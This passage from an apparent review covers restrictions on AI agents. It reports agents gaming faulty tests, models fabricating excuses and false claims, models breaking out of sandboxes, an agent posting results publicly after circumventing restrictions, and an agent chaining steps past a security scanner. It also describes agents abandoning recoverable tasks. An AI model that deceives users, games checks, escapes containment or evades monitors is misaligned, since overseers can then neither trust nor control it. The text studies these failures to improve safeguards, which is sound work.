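| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90% | 26% | 0.6% | 0.9% | 69% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 87% | 14% | 3.3% | 0% | 82% |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 49% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% |

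Even without the tool, the agents could end a run honestly by submitting their work marked as untested. The tool added an exit specifically for this situation and came with a message that not finishing was acceptable. Chen and colleagues introduced the tool and its instructions together, so their experiment cannot show which mattered more.

Shorter runs also leave fewer opportunities for unsafe requests. Tool calls made after agents had sufficient evidence fell by 55%, while runs with unsafe requests fell by 83%. If every call carried the same risk, shorter runs could not explain the whole drop. But the risk may be higher late in a run, when ordinary attempts have failed. In one run that Chen and colleagues describe, the unsafe requests came at steps 69 and 74. The tool reduced unsafe behaviour, but it may not have made the agents more careful while they were still working.

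The tool also made some agents give up too soon. With one of the temporary faults, agents filed a ticket and stopped in ten of 816 runs, although the environment would have recovered after two failed calls. All ten runs left the bug unrepaired, and nine came from GPT-5.6 Terra, which abandoned about 9% of its runs with this fault. The average success rate across all models barely changed on tasks with temporary faults or no faults.

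Handing over a task is useful only if the recipient can continue it. GPT-5.6 Terra, used as a judge, rated 3,149 tickets and found that 74.1% contained enough information to act on. Nearly all the tickets named the obstacle and the help needed, but 35.7% did not fully describe what the agent had already changed or tested. In the shop, the engineer might learn that the server rejected a restart but not that the agent had already edited the configuration. The judge was given only the task and the ticket, so it could not check whether a ticket was accurate. It also rated its own model's tickets highest, although it was not told which model had written each one.

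The two Qwen models often ignored the tool. They usually submitted work marked as untested, which was honest, but they did not ask anyone to remove the obstacle. For the smaller model, Chen and colleagues added a monitor, software that detects a telling series of failures, reminds the agent of them and offers it a partly completed ticket. On 102 new tasks, each with five different barriers, the agent asked for help in 42.5% of runs with the monitor, up from 16.3% without it.

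In that test, a script removed the barrier whenever the agent asked for help, and the agent resumed work. The share of tasks it solved rose from 7.6% to 21.8%. Most of the gain came on tasks where the agent could not read or edit certain files. The reminder made little difference to success on tasks with no barrier. In the shop, a person would have to answer the ticket, and a ticket filed at midnight may wait until morning. Still, answering one ticket for a blocked task takes less attention than approving every action.

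### When a search tool returns a refusal

A search tool normally returns its closest matches even when none of them answers the question, and an agent may then base its answer on irrelevant text. In *Search Engines Never Say No*, Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026) tested what happens if the tool returns a refusal instead. This restriction applies when information is missing rather than when an action is forbidden, but in both cases the agent has to decide whether to stop.

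The researchers used 557 factual questions and a collection of 21 million Wikipedia passages. For each question, they removed every passage that could be used to answer it. The tool then returned a short message that it had found no reliable results and that the information might not be there. The table shows how often the agents declined to answer, averaged over the two sets of questions.

| Agent | Ordinary search results | Refusal | Refusal that suggests another search or the answer "unknown" | No refusal, but a standing instruction to answer "unknown" without evidence |
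|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14% | 94% | 97% | 19% |
| Qwen3-32B | 31% | 100% | 100% | 42% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28% | 57% | 81% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2% | 3% | 5% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1% | 4% | 6% | 21% |
| Search-R1 | 0% | 1% | 5% | not tested |

Across the two Qwen models and Haiku, the plain refusal cut wrong answers from 64.5% to 10.5%. Search-R1 continued despite the refusal. In 72% of the runs where it answered wrongly after a refusal, its reasoning described findings that no search had returned. Its developers had trained it by rewarding only answers that matched the correct one, so it was never rewarded for answering "unknown". That fits the explanation of over-persistence, but evidence from one model is not enough to establish it.

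Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 answered from memory instead. When the tool refused, they got 39% of the questions right and about 43% wrong, though the automatic scoring may have counted some correct answers as wrong. These two models responded more to a standing instruction than to anything in the tool's message, while Qwen and Haiku responded more to the message. A developer who does not know which model an agent will use therefore has good reason to put the instruction in both the standing instructions and the tool's message.

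The wording of the refusal also mattered. Adding a low-confidence warning above the usual search results had almost no effect on the two models tested, which still answered from those results. Giving a reason also helps with enforced rules. *LEANGUARD* (2026) tested such rules on five models. Agents that were told why a rule had denied an action later met the requirement and completed 9.1% of the denied actions, compared with 5.5% for agents given no reason. Blocked calls fell from 983 to 719, which suggests that agents blindly repeated fewer of them. The recovery rate stayed low, but many of the denied actions presumably should not have gone ahead.

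An agent that obeys a search tool's refusal misses the answer whenever the refusal is mistaken. Chandradevan and colleagues knew which questions had no answer, whereas a real search tool has to predict this. When a language model judged the passages, the tool returned a refusal for 61% to 71% of the unanswerable questions, but also for 28% to 36% of the answerable ones.

### Restrictions that cannot all be satisfied

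An agent can report a locked file truthfully without breaking any rule. Several restrictions together may leave no such option. Suppose a bank gives its customer service agent four rules:

- Always try to help the customer.
- Reveal no balance until the customer's identity has been confirmed.
- Stay in the role of a bank employee.
- Never mention these rules or send the customer elsewhere.

Each rule has a plausible purpose. But if the identity check is out of order and a customer asks for her balance, giving her the figure would break the identity rule. Explaining why the agent cannot give it would reveal a rule, and suggesting that she visit a branch would send her elsewhere. The agent could appear to satisfy all four rules by inventing a computer failure, because none of them forbids lying.

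Rodríguez, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026), in *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?*, call this behaviour constraint-evasive fabrication. The researchers, who work at JPMorgan, first noticed it while testing a banking agent built on GPT-4o. When a user threatened that the agent's connection would "die", the agent replied with what looked like error messages from a crashed program. It returned to normal once the user offered the one-time password it had asked for. The researchers say no such errors had occurred, and they are probably right, because the messages included supposed memory addresses with the letter "w", which cannot appear in a genuine address in that format.

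They then ran an experiment in which software blocked the customer's request and a second model played an increasingly frustrated customer. Nine levels of pressure made it progressively harder for the agent to reply truthfully. The table shows the customer billing agent's fabrications by turn, where a turn is one exchange between customer and agent.

| Level | What the researchers added | Turns with fabrication |
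|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing beyond the blocked request | 0 of 360 across levels 0–3 |
| 1 | A warning that the agent might be decommissioned | |
| 2 | Permission to give plausible explanations | |
| 3 | Hints towards strategies like fabrication | |
| 4 | Alerts when the agent breaks a rule | 0 of 60 |
| 5 | Removal of all account data, and detection of any departure from the role | 22 of 300 |
| 6 | A statement that the agent does not know the bank's policies | 4 of 30 |
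| 7 | A ban on retracting earlier claims, plus example excuses and fragments of error messages | 100 of 300 |
| 8 | A customer who presents evidence against the agent's story | Overt technical excuses gave way to one unsupported cover story |

The counts at levels 5 and 7 include eight long sessions of 60 turns each. The agent fabricated information in six of them, in 1 to 30 turns per session. In one case at level 5, it told the customer that two of the bank's systems were taking too long to complete a hand-off. Its prompt mentioned no hand-off, only a records screen that was still loading.

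### How far the banking study goes

Rodríguez and colleagues describe the fabrication as spontaneous, but their instructions weaken that claim. Each level kept the instructions from the previous ones, so an agent at level 5 had already received hints towards fabrication and permission to give plausible explanations. Those additions did not cause fabrication by themselves, since agents did not fabricate at levels 2 and 3. They may still have contributed once other replies became harder, and the researchers did not test level 5 without them. At level 7, the prompt even supplied examples and pieces of error messages for the agent to complete.

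The higher levels probably also left the agent some honest way to respond. It could have kept repeating that the records were still loading, which was true according to its prompt and consistent with its role. Two of the eight long sessions had no fabrication, including one at level 7. The restrictions evidently made it harder, but not impossible, for the agent to stay honest.

At low pressure, the agent avoided inventing excuses partly by breaking other rules. Over the 360 turns at levels 0 to 3, it revealed data from its prompt 62 times and dropped its role 26 times. The paper's table lists no fabrication at level 4, but the text describes the agent citing audit restrictions that did not exist. The tighter restrictions stopped the data leaks, but false explanations then appeared in their place.

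Rodríguez and colleagues also report that fabrication is hard to reverse. When they gave the agent the real balance before it had fabricated anything, it used the figure. When they gave it the balance after it had offered several false explanations, it ignored the figure and continued its story. The finding rests on six trials, each under a different condition, and at level 7 the agent had instructions not to retract its earlier claims.

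The study used only one model, released in 2024, and the researchers have not published their data. The study gives good reason to believe that a set of restrictions can push an agent towards lying, but it cannot show how often this happens in ordinary customer service, where conversations are usually shorter than 60 turns.

### Conflicting demands in newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated the banking experiment on newer models. The nearest test is *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026), which simulates a workplace where agents divide up tasks for the employees they represent. Two employees, Alice and Carol, have each told colleagues in confidence that they want to avoid working with Bob because of past harassment. One of them has to work with him, and another agent keeps asking for concrete reasons. Alice's agent can be honest, keep her secret or get her the task she prefers,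 but it cannot be sure of doing all three.

Of 140 agents built on seven open-weight models, 135 tried to avoid the task with Bob. Of these, 41 made false claims, such as that Alice was well prepared for the other task. Another 66 presented a true but minor consideration as the real reason. The remaining 28 misled nobody, mostly by declining to explain. Agents could therefore try to avoid the task without misleading anyone, but only about a fifth did so. In most runs, the team never agreed on who would do what.

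The researchers also varied the instruction to keep private information confidential.

| Confidentiality instruction | Revealed the wish to avoid Bob | Made a false claim | Misled without a false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 21% | 38% |
| General | 29% | 29% | 47% |
| Strict and specific | 1% | 28% | 41% |

Restricting disclosure made deception more common, much as in the bank. The strict instruction prevented nearly all the disclosures that still occurred under the general one, without increasing deception further. If the employees' privacy matters, the strict version is clearly better.

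Newer commercial models differed in their behavior. Claude Opus 5 made false claims in 4 of 20 cases and misled in other ways in 11. GPT-5.6 Sol did not mislead anyone in 11 of 20 cases, but in a variant that offered a convenient excuse, it used the excuse in 8 of 10 runs. That variant also included the strict confidentiality instruction, which may explain part of the change. Still, the result supports the concern that the examples in the banking prompt encouraged fabrication. All of these results come from one invented scenario, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often agents deceive elsewhere.

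Agents can also settle a conflict without telling anyone about it. In *Silent Arbitration*, Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026) gave five small and mid-sized models two opposing roles with equal authority, such as being both risk-seeking and risk-averse. The models raised the conflict in 96% of their answers when asked directly whether the roles were compatible, but half of their answers to ordinary tasks never mentioned it. Their silence evidently did not come from a failure to notice the conflict.

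The problem was worse when the models acted through tools. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) examines 1,383 runs in which a user's stored preference conflicted with an instruction for carrying out the task. The agent stated the conflict in 5.1% of runs, stopped to ask in 5.9%, and disclosed nothing in the other 89.0%. When an agent resolved the conflict by calling a tool, it almost always output only the tool call. Such an agent needs a separate field or tool for reporting conflicts, because its normal output has no place for them.

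### Leaving an honest way to stop

Better instructions can make an honest report much more likely. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) gave seven models 20 small programming tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. Each task had a written specification and five tests, one of which contradicted the specification. The agent had to follow the specification and leave the tests alone, but its work would be accepted only if it passed all five tests.

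Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated, and they reported the faulty test in 238 of 240 runs. The other five models cheated in 65% to 100% of runs, usually by making their code fit the faulty test. They clearly explained the conflict to the user in only 30% of their 467 cheating runs, although they had identified it in their reasoning in at least 97%.

The researchers then told the agents that the specification took priority, that they should leave the faulty test failing, and that they could report the conflict. None of the seven models cheated in the next 280 runs. This was an exploratory addition to the study, but a drop from such high rates to zero is unlikely to be chance. The result is a best case, because the guidance resolved the exact conflict the agents would face, and operators often won't know in advance which instructions will conflict.

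Giving agents a more general way to stop can also reduce cheating. In *ImpossibleBench* (2025), a similar test on larger programming tasks, agents could stop and ask for a person when they found an error in the task. With this option, cheating fell from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for OpenAI's o3, with a relatively small loss of performance on ordinary tasks. The option helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less, just as the escalation tool in ImpasseBench helped some models more than others.

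Telling an agent to behave well is less dependable. When Taraz and colleagues added an instruction never to lie, false claims did not become less common. The instruction added another demand without resolving the existing conflict, whereas the guidance from Ozer and Nti specified which demand took priority. *CheatBench* (2026), a comparison of nine agents, also reports that explicit reminders can greatly reduce cheating but do not reliably prevent it. It cautions that an obviously impossible task may leave an agent unsure what the user expects. Some cheating in these experiments may therefore reflect unclear instructions, which is another reason to state what the agent should do when it cannot succeed.

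The bank could fix this by approving a truthful reply in advance, such as "I can't show your balance here, but a colleague can help." It would also need to make an exception for this case to its ban on sending customers elsewhere. The identity rule could stay just as strict, since the customer still would not get the balance without confirming who she was. Rodríguez and colleagues also suggest that software check, before each reply, whether the agent can satisfy all its restrictions, and pass the conversation to a person if it cannot. They have not tested either this check or training agents to admit that they are stuck.

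Rodríguez and colleagues point out that an attacker could ask many questions and work out the hidden rules from an agent's honest explanations. The bank can limit this risk by having the agent state what it cannot do and who can help, without listing the conditions that would unlock the account. The shop can be more open with its own engineer, who needs to know which permission stopped the restart and what the agent had already changed.

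## Sealed environments, pauses and bans: costs to organisations

An organisation that cannot rely on an agent to obey restrictions can put everything valuable out of the agent's reach. It can seal the agent in a sandbox, pause the work until conditions are safer, or ban the agent. These measures can limit damage however the agent behaves, but they also stop useful work. Anthropic and OpenAI sealed environments and paused work in 2026, and their accounts describe what they gave up and which weaknesses remained.

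### What it takes to seal an environment

A sandbox with no network connection protects the online shop's live systems even if no filter catches a dangerous command and the engineer never reads a prompt. It also protects them against mistakes that nobody thought to write a rule about.

But the agent will soon need something from outside. If the release fails because a software package is out of date, the agent cannot download the new version. It also cannot look up an unfamiliar error message or check that the payment provider accepts a test payment. The engineer could set up a local store of packages and an imitation payment service, but someone has to configure both and keep them up to date. If the real payment service changes and the imitation does not, a repair that worked in the sandbox may fail on the live site. Connecting the sandbox to the real service avoids that problem, but it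 also gives the agent a route out of the sandbox.

The seal itself also needs checking, because a sandbox with a mistake in its settings can look just like a closed one. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on August 31, asks outside organisations to take several precautions when they run cybersecurity tests on its unreleased models:

- Block internet access by default, allow a connection only to the model itself, and verify this before every evaluation.
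- Have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox, first by examining its configuration and then by trying to get out. People should supervise closely, ideally with a second sandbox around the first.
- Confirm that the task can be solved, since agents often look for other routes when it cannot.
- Monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic throughout, and end any run that goes beyond its permitted scope.

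The shop would not need all of this to repair a release. Anthropic wrote the list for hacking tests that are run many thousands of times on a model with its usual safeguards reduced. Still, anyone who relies on a sandbox has to check that it is closed, and check again when its settings change.

### What tightening took at Anthropic

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during three cybersecurity tests that were meant to be offline. It later found a fourth case from January. In August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test that deliberately gave it internet access.

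Anthropic had already begun to tighten its controls in the spring, before it knew about any of these incidents. Anthropic describes these earlier measures:

- In April, it froze all changes to its production training environments for about a month. These are the simulated tasks on which models learn by reinforcement. During the freeze it flagged over 10% of them for problems such as broken tasks, faulty settings and rewards that a model could earn by cheating. Each flagged environment stayed out of use until someone had fixed it.
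- It moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Some researchers also left their usual work on training to help with safeguards and security.
- Its product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer.

The later measures were responses to the incidents:

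- Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models, and briefly paused its own.
- It paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks. At the end of August most of this training had resumed, but some environments were still waiting for a manual review or an improved filter.
- It moved high-risk cybersecurity tests to stronger sandboxes and added a filter that looks for attempts to escape. The filter blocks the tool call, ends the task and alerts a person.

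Anthropic gives no figure for the total cost. If each of the 150 engineers spent two months on the spring effort, that is 25 years of working time, not counting the researchers' time or the delayed features. But not all of this was due to restrictions on agents. Anthropic was also worried that well-resourced attackers would try to steal its models, and much of the work, such as reducing the number of accounts with access to customer data, would be useful to a company with no agents.

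The freeze on training environments has the best evidence of a benefit. Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments that had let models cheat or could have. In simulated tests, the model tried to break out of its sandbox, attacked other systems and repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less. Training on many flawed environments at once can therefore do serious damage, but the experiment does not measure how much worse the public models would have been without the freeze, because their training would have mixed the flawed environments with many sound ones.

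The freeze also missed some flawed environments, which stayed in training longer than they should have because human reviewers dismissed some automated warnings as false alarms. Anthropic is now making warnings harder to dismiss, which will presumably keep more environments without flaws out of use while someone checks them.

### A weak point in someone else's environment

The four offline tests that went wrong all ran in environments built by one outside partner, not in Anthropic's own systems. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler identifies the partner as Irregular. A misconfiguration had left the machines connected to the internet, and neither company knew until additional monitoring revealed it.

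Anthropic had spent months hardening systems that played no part in the incidents. It acknowledges that this work did not cover evaluations, especially those run by third parties. It monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but for most it had software review a sample of the records afterwards.

The company-wide security effort cannot have pushed this risk onto the partner, because the earliest incident happened in January and the effort began in April. Anthropic had overlooked a risk that already existed. A company that seals its own systems can also overlook risks from a contractor, a cloud provider or a forgotten test server.

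The tests also depended unusually heavily on the environment being sealed. Evaluators want to know what a model can do, so they run it without the filters that block hacking in the released product. With those filters off, Anthropic relied largely on how the environment was configured. In September, Anthropic replayed the three incidents it had disclosed in July and found that the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three, while auto mode would have blocked two. These checks used known cases, so they may overstate how well the filters would handle a new one. But they suggest that evaluators can safely remove a filter to get a more accurate test only if something else takes its place.

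Investigating the incidents was a large job. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 test records but missed the fourth incident because it overlooked a set of records from tests that also had internet access. It then widened the search to about 481 million records. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million (about 2%) that a first scan picked out, and found no further incidents of similar severity. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has agreed to investigate independently. Until it reports, nearly all the detail comes from Anthropic, whose own controls failed.

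Another, less visible drawback of the pause was that nobody outside Anthropic was running cybersecurity evaluations on its unreleased models. Such tests are one way to discover that a model is dangerous, so a long suspension could leave a company knowing less about its own risks. Anthropic has since resumed the outside evaluations under the new requirements, which also make the partners responsible for part of the upkeep.

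### Telling an agent that it is offline

All four prompts told Claude that it had no internet access. When the seal failed, that statement became false and the models reached real websites. Anthropic believes the false statement may have led Claude to question whether the systems it found were real. In one test, the fictional target also shared its name with a real website.

The false statement is only part of the explanation, and Anthropic's view of it has changed. In July the company attributed the attacks mainly to the models' belief that everything was simulated. By September, Anthropic had concluded that the models tended to interpret evidence in whatever way let them continue. The three models it studied in depth behaved differently:

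- Claude Mythos 5 kept describing its surroundings as a simulation despite strong evidence against this. Researchers reran parts of the test with clearer signs that the systems were real. The model became more likely to mention possible harm but carried on much as before, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.
- An internal research model spent a long time checking and decided that it was using a replica of the entire internet. It later realised its mistake and stopped. In most reruns it continued the attack, so its restraint may have been luck.
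- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company. It assumed that the company was part of the exercise because it could reach the company's systems and the name matched.

A more accurate description of the environment might therefore have done little to stop Mythos 5. Opus 4.7 had already worked out that its target was real, but none of the prompts included a rule about which targets it could attack. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead significantly less often.

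Anthropic now asks evaluators to list the permitted targets and actions in every prompt, and to phrase limits as instructions. Evaluators should write "You should not access the internet" instead of telling the model that it has no access, because that claim would mislead the model if someone had left a connection open.

The shop could make the same mistake if the engineer tells the agent it is working on a copy of the database, but a setting still points to the real one. The agent would then have good reason to think deleting records is harmless. An instruction not to delete customer records without permission would still apply, but it would also slow the agent down when the database really is a copy. The engineer might therefore allow deletions in the copy only after checking the connection.

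A model's belief that it is in a simulation can also mislead a monitor. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads a model's reasoning after a run, and it missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake. Auto mode's filter never receives the agent's reasoning, so it does not have this weakness.

### What tests can no longer show

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, describes further problems. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, reached data that required a token or a fee, and got around limits in one of its own web tools. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact and considers them much less severe than the earlier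 incidents.

One of the forms was a false tip to the Philadelphia police about an unsolved murder, according to Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026). Anthropic had already disconnected some of its riskiest cybersecurity evaluations, and it then suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The suspension will last until the company has confirmed that its safeguards and monitoring can stop this kind of behaviour.

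A properly sealed test cannot send a false tip to the police. It can show whether Claude would fill in an imitation of the form, but only if someone thought to build one, and few test designers would have anticipated this case. The live web produces such situations without anyone planning them. It also contains sites that change between visits, people who reply, and instructions planted by real attackers. A test on saved pages lacks most of this, and it cannot measure how often a safeguard wrongly blocks harmless actions on sites that were not saved.

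Results from a simulation can also be hard to interpret. Anthropic simulated the Mythos 5 incident and ran newer models in it. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating that the environment was simulated, and this time they were right. The 30% could reflect a dangerous habit of dismissing evidence, or a correct judgement that nobody would be hurt. Anthropic is cautious about applying the result to the real world.

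In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six models they studied made the right decision less often in the tests. The tests therefore made the models look less safe than they were in real use, although one might expect sealed tests to make models look safer because they behave better when they suspect a test.

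The models' guesses about the purpose of the test seem to matter more than their awareness of being tested. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Its success rate rose substantially when it was told the test's real purpose and fell substantially when it was given a false one. An agent that mistakes a test of restraint for a test of skill might bypass an obstacle that it would respect in real use. If so, a more realistic sealed environment helps only if it also stops agents from misjudging what the evaluators want.

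Sealed tests can exaggerate the failures they cover and miss others entirely. Anthropic's tests before release did not reveal that misbehaviour as severe as the Mythos 5 incident was possible. The company had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality.

Awareness of being tested may be affecting models' choices more often. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines Anthropic's published safety report on Claude Mythos 5.2. A judge model found signs in 43% of the test records that this awareness had shaped one of the model's choices, compared with 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that the report gives little information about whether those choices became safer or more dangerous, or by how much. Without that information, nobody can correct the test results for the effect.

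Anthropic will reconnect its tests only once it has proof that its safeguards work, but the most convincing proof would come from tests with live access. Replaying old incidents offline can provide some of the evidence. After that, someone has to try the safeguards on a small scale in real conditions.

### OpenAI's return to limited use

OpenAI took roughly that approach with a model designed to work on its own for very long periods. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026) explains that staff used the model internally under monitoring before any wider release. They saw failures that existing tests had not revealed, so the company paused access, built new safeguards and then restored access for limited internal use.

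In one case, staff told the model to post its results on a coding benchmark only to an internal chat service, but the benchmark's instructions asked for a public submission. The model followed the benchmark's instructions and spent an hour finding a way past the sandbox's restrictions to post the results publicly. Earlier models had given up at the same point, so people designing tests around them had little reason to check what an agent might do after an hour of trying.

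In another case, a security scanner blocked the model while it was searching for other systems' private solutions to a problem. The model then got past the scanner through a series of steps that each looked acceptable on its own. OpenAI concluded that a long-running agent needs a monitor that considers the whole run, much as Kaptein and colleagues had argued for agents in general.

During the pause, OpenAI turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to remember instructions better over long runs. It also built a monitor that can halt a session and alert the user, who may let the work continue if the alarm was false. Before restoring access, the company replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. The company has seen no serious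 circumvention in the several weeks since.

OpenAI argues from this that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, so testing has to continue during limited, monitored use. The two cases support this argument well. The evidence that the repaired system is safe is weaker, because OpenAI drew the replayed situations from the failures it had just fixed, and several weeks of limited use may be too short for a rare failure to appear.

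A company that learns about failures from real use also has to accept some of their consequences. OpenAI quickly closed the agent's public submission, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cite it. The agent had released only a faster way to train a small language model. If it had published customer records, closing the page would not have contained them either. Limited use is a good way to discover unknown failures when the agent can reach only things the company can tolerate losing or having disclosed.

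OpenAI describes the first version of its safeguards as deliberately conservative and has since adjusted them to cause fewer unnecessary interruptions. It could not have made these adjustments under a complete ban, because with all work stopped there would have been no false alarms to measure.

The company then went through two larger pauses. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company halted development in July after disclosing a cyberattack by its agents on Hugging Face, an AI start-up. It did so again in late September, after finding that agents searching US government websites had gone beyond their instructions. The second pause does not prove that the fixes from the first had failed, because the government incidents took place in the summer and some may have preceded those fixes.

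Another reason for OpenAI to be cautious was that a sandbox that held a weaker model might not hold its next one, Astra. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August, early evidence suggested that Astra might reach the company's "critical" level of hacking ability.

Training resumed on October 23, about four weeks after the second pause began. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that the company barred internet access during training of its most advanced models. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes the offline environments the company used instead. When OpenAI had its strongest models attack these environments, the models found ways out of hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and ways to communicate between tasks that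 should have been isolated. Even a carefully sealed environment can therefore have gaps, and a stronger agent may find more of them, so a company has to search for them again as its models improve. Each search takes computing power and skilled staff.

OpenAI expects to pause again as new problems emerge. A company that expects repeated pauses has to budget for them. It also has to decide in advance what would end one, as Anthropic did with its reassigned teams. Neither company has stopped development altogether, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

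### Workplace limits and bans

Most employers don't train frontier models, but they face a similar choice about the agents their staff use. They can limit an agent's autonomy without removing it entirely. Anthropic runs its staff's most autonomous agents in sandboxes or behind auto mode's filter, and uses software to review changes to infrastructure code before they take effect. It is also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protection. Lee and colleagues report from their interviews that one IBM team went further and replaced its adaptable agent with a fixed workflow.

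The shop could let its agent read logs and write a proposed repair for the engineer to check and deploy. This takes some of the engineer's time but keeps most of the agent's help with the diagnosis. Under a ban, the shop would lose that help too, and the engineer might respond by pasting the logs into a personal AI account that the shop cannot monitor.

Bans could plausibly push staff towards unapproved tools, but a survey that finds staff using such tools does not show that a ban caused it. The employees may have started before the ban, may not know about it, or may want a tool that the company has not yet approved. A ban also changes what counts as unapproved. If a company bans an agent that 30 employees use with permission, and 20 stop while 10 continue in secret, unapproved use rises from 0 to 10 people even though the total number of users falls by two-thirds.

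The ban's effect on the company's safety depends on how risky the remaining use is. If each secret user creates the same risk as before, the ban has cut the total risk by two-thirds, but it has increased the total if secret use is more than three times as risky. Secret use may well be riskier, since the company has no logs, cannot set permissions and may never hear about an accident. But it could be safer, because an agent on a personal account may have no access to the company's servers unless an employee provides it.

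There is better evidence that individuals get around controls that obstruct them. For example, many Claude Code users have turned off approval prompts, and one Cursor user turned off deletion protection. But these people were changing settings in tools they were free to use. Defying an employer is a bigger step because employees could lose their jobs. These cases therefore make the concern about bans reasonable, but they don't show how many employees would ignore one.

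A company that wants to ban an agent can reduce the temptation to break the ban by first finding out what staff use the agent for. If the shop's engineer mainly wants help with error messages, an approved assistant that can read logs but not change anything would meet most of that need. The company could then ban only agents with access to the live servers.

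## Measuring whether a tighter restriction is worth it

A company can easily count the actions a tighter restriction stopped, but that count doesn't show whether the company is better off, because some of those actions were harmless and some of the harm may have moved elsewhere. To find out, the company has to compare the restriction with what the company would otherwise do, counting both the harm prevented and the work lost.

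### A comparison in five steps

Suppose the online shop is considering a filter for its deployment agent.

1. Name the harm. "Unsafe behaviour" is too vague to count. "A change to the live database that the engineer did not ask for" is specific enough for two people reading the same log to agree on.
2. Choose the realistic alternative. If the shop would otherwise use approval prompts, the comparison is with approval prompts as the engineer actually answers them.
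3. Run the same tasks with and without the filter, using the same model. Repeat each task several times, since an agent may take different steps on each run.
4. Count both errors, false blocks and missed harms. Runs in which the filter crashes or gives no usable answer stay in the count.
5. Look for costs outside the test, such as upkeep, waiting, and engineers who do the job by hand because the agent has become too slow.

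The second step is easy to get wrong. Anthropic writes that auto mode's 17% miss rate is a substantial improvement for someone who had switched off all permission checks, but arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully. Few people seem to be that careful. Anthropic's paid testers stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands, and a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks off. A company that compares a filter with an ideal reviewer may therefore reject the filter and keep a much weaker protection.

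The shop can measure its own starting point by checking its settings for how often staff turn prompts off. It could also test its own staff with planted dangerous commands, as Anthropic did.

The fourth step matters because some filters often fail to give valid output. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) tested whether guardrails respect a user's authorisation, and one guardrail gave invalid output on 67 of 160 inputs. Without those inputs, its score would have covered only the other 93.

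Running tasks both ways can also reveal a loss that is hard to see in an average. *SkillGuard* (2026) tested a permission system for skills, which are packages of instructions and code that extend what an agent can do. Over 124 runs of harmless tasks, completion fell from 87.1% to 80.6%, or by eight runs. The whole drop came from OpenAI's Codex, while completion did not change for the other two agents. If Codex had about a third of the runs, its completion rate dropped by nearly 20 percentage points.

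A difference of eight runs could be chance, depending on how many individual results changed. If eight tasks failed only with SkillGuard and none failed only without it, chance would produce a split that uneven less than 1% of the time. If 16 failed only with it and 8 only without it, the net loss is still eight, but chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 15% of the time. A report of a paired test should therefore give both counts.

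### What each measure leaves out

| Measure | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success | Attacks that achieve their aim | Harm without an attacker, and work lost to blocking |
| Policy violations | Actions that break a written rule | Harm that no rule covers, and how serious each violation was |
| Task completion | Legitimate tasks the agent finishes | Damage along the way, and tasks people stopped giving it |
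| False blocks on real traffic | Harmless actions stopped in ordinary use | Missed harms |
| Reviewer time | Minutes spent on prompts and blocked actions | Whether the review caught anything |
| Delay | Extra time per task | Whether anyone was waiting |
| Computing cost | Extra tokens or processor time | Staff time for upkeep |

A low attack success rate may not carry over to other attacks. According to *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), the safety filter Llama-Guard-3-8B missed 15% of violations in one collection and 46% of planted instructions in another, with false-block rates of 9% and 10%. The shop's test therefore needs to include examples of the kinds of harm the shop itself faces.

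A restriction may also contribute little to a low attack success rate. Anthropic commissioned the testing firm Trajectory Labs to attack its agents with planted instructions. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against its current models with auto mode on. With permission checks bypassed, the average success rate was only 0.09%. Because the models resisted nearly every attack without auto mode, this test could hardly show how much auto mode added.

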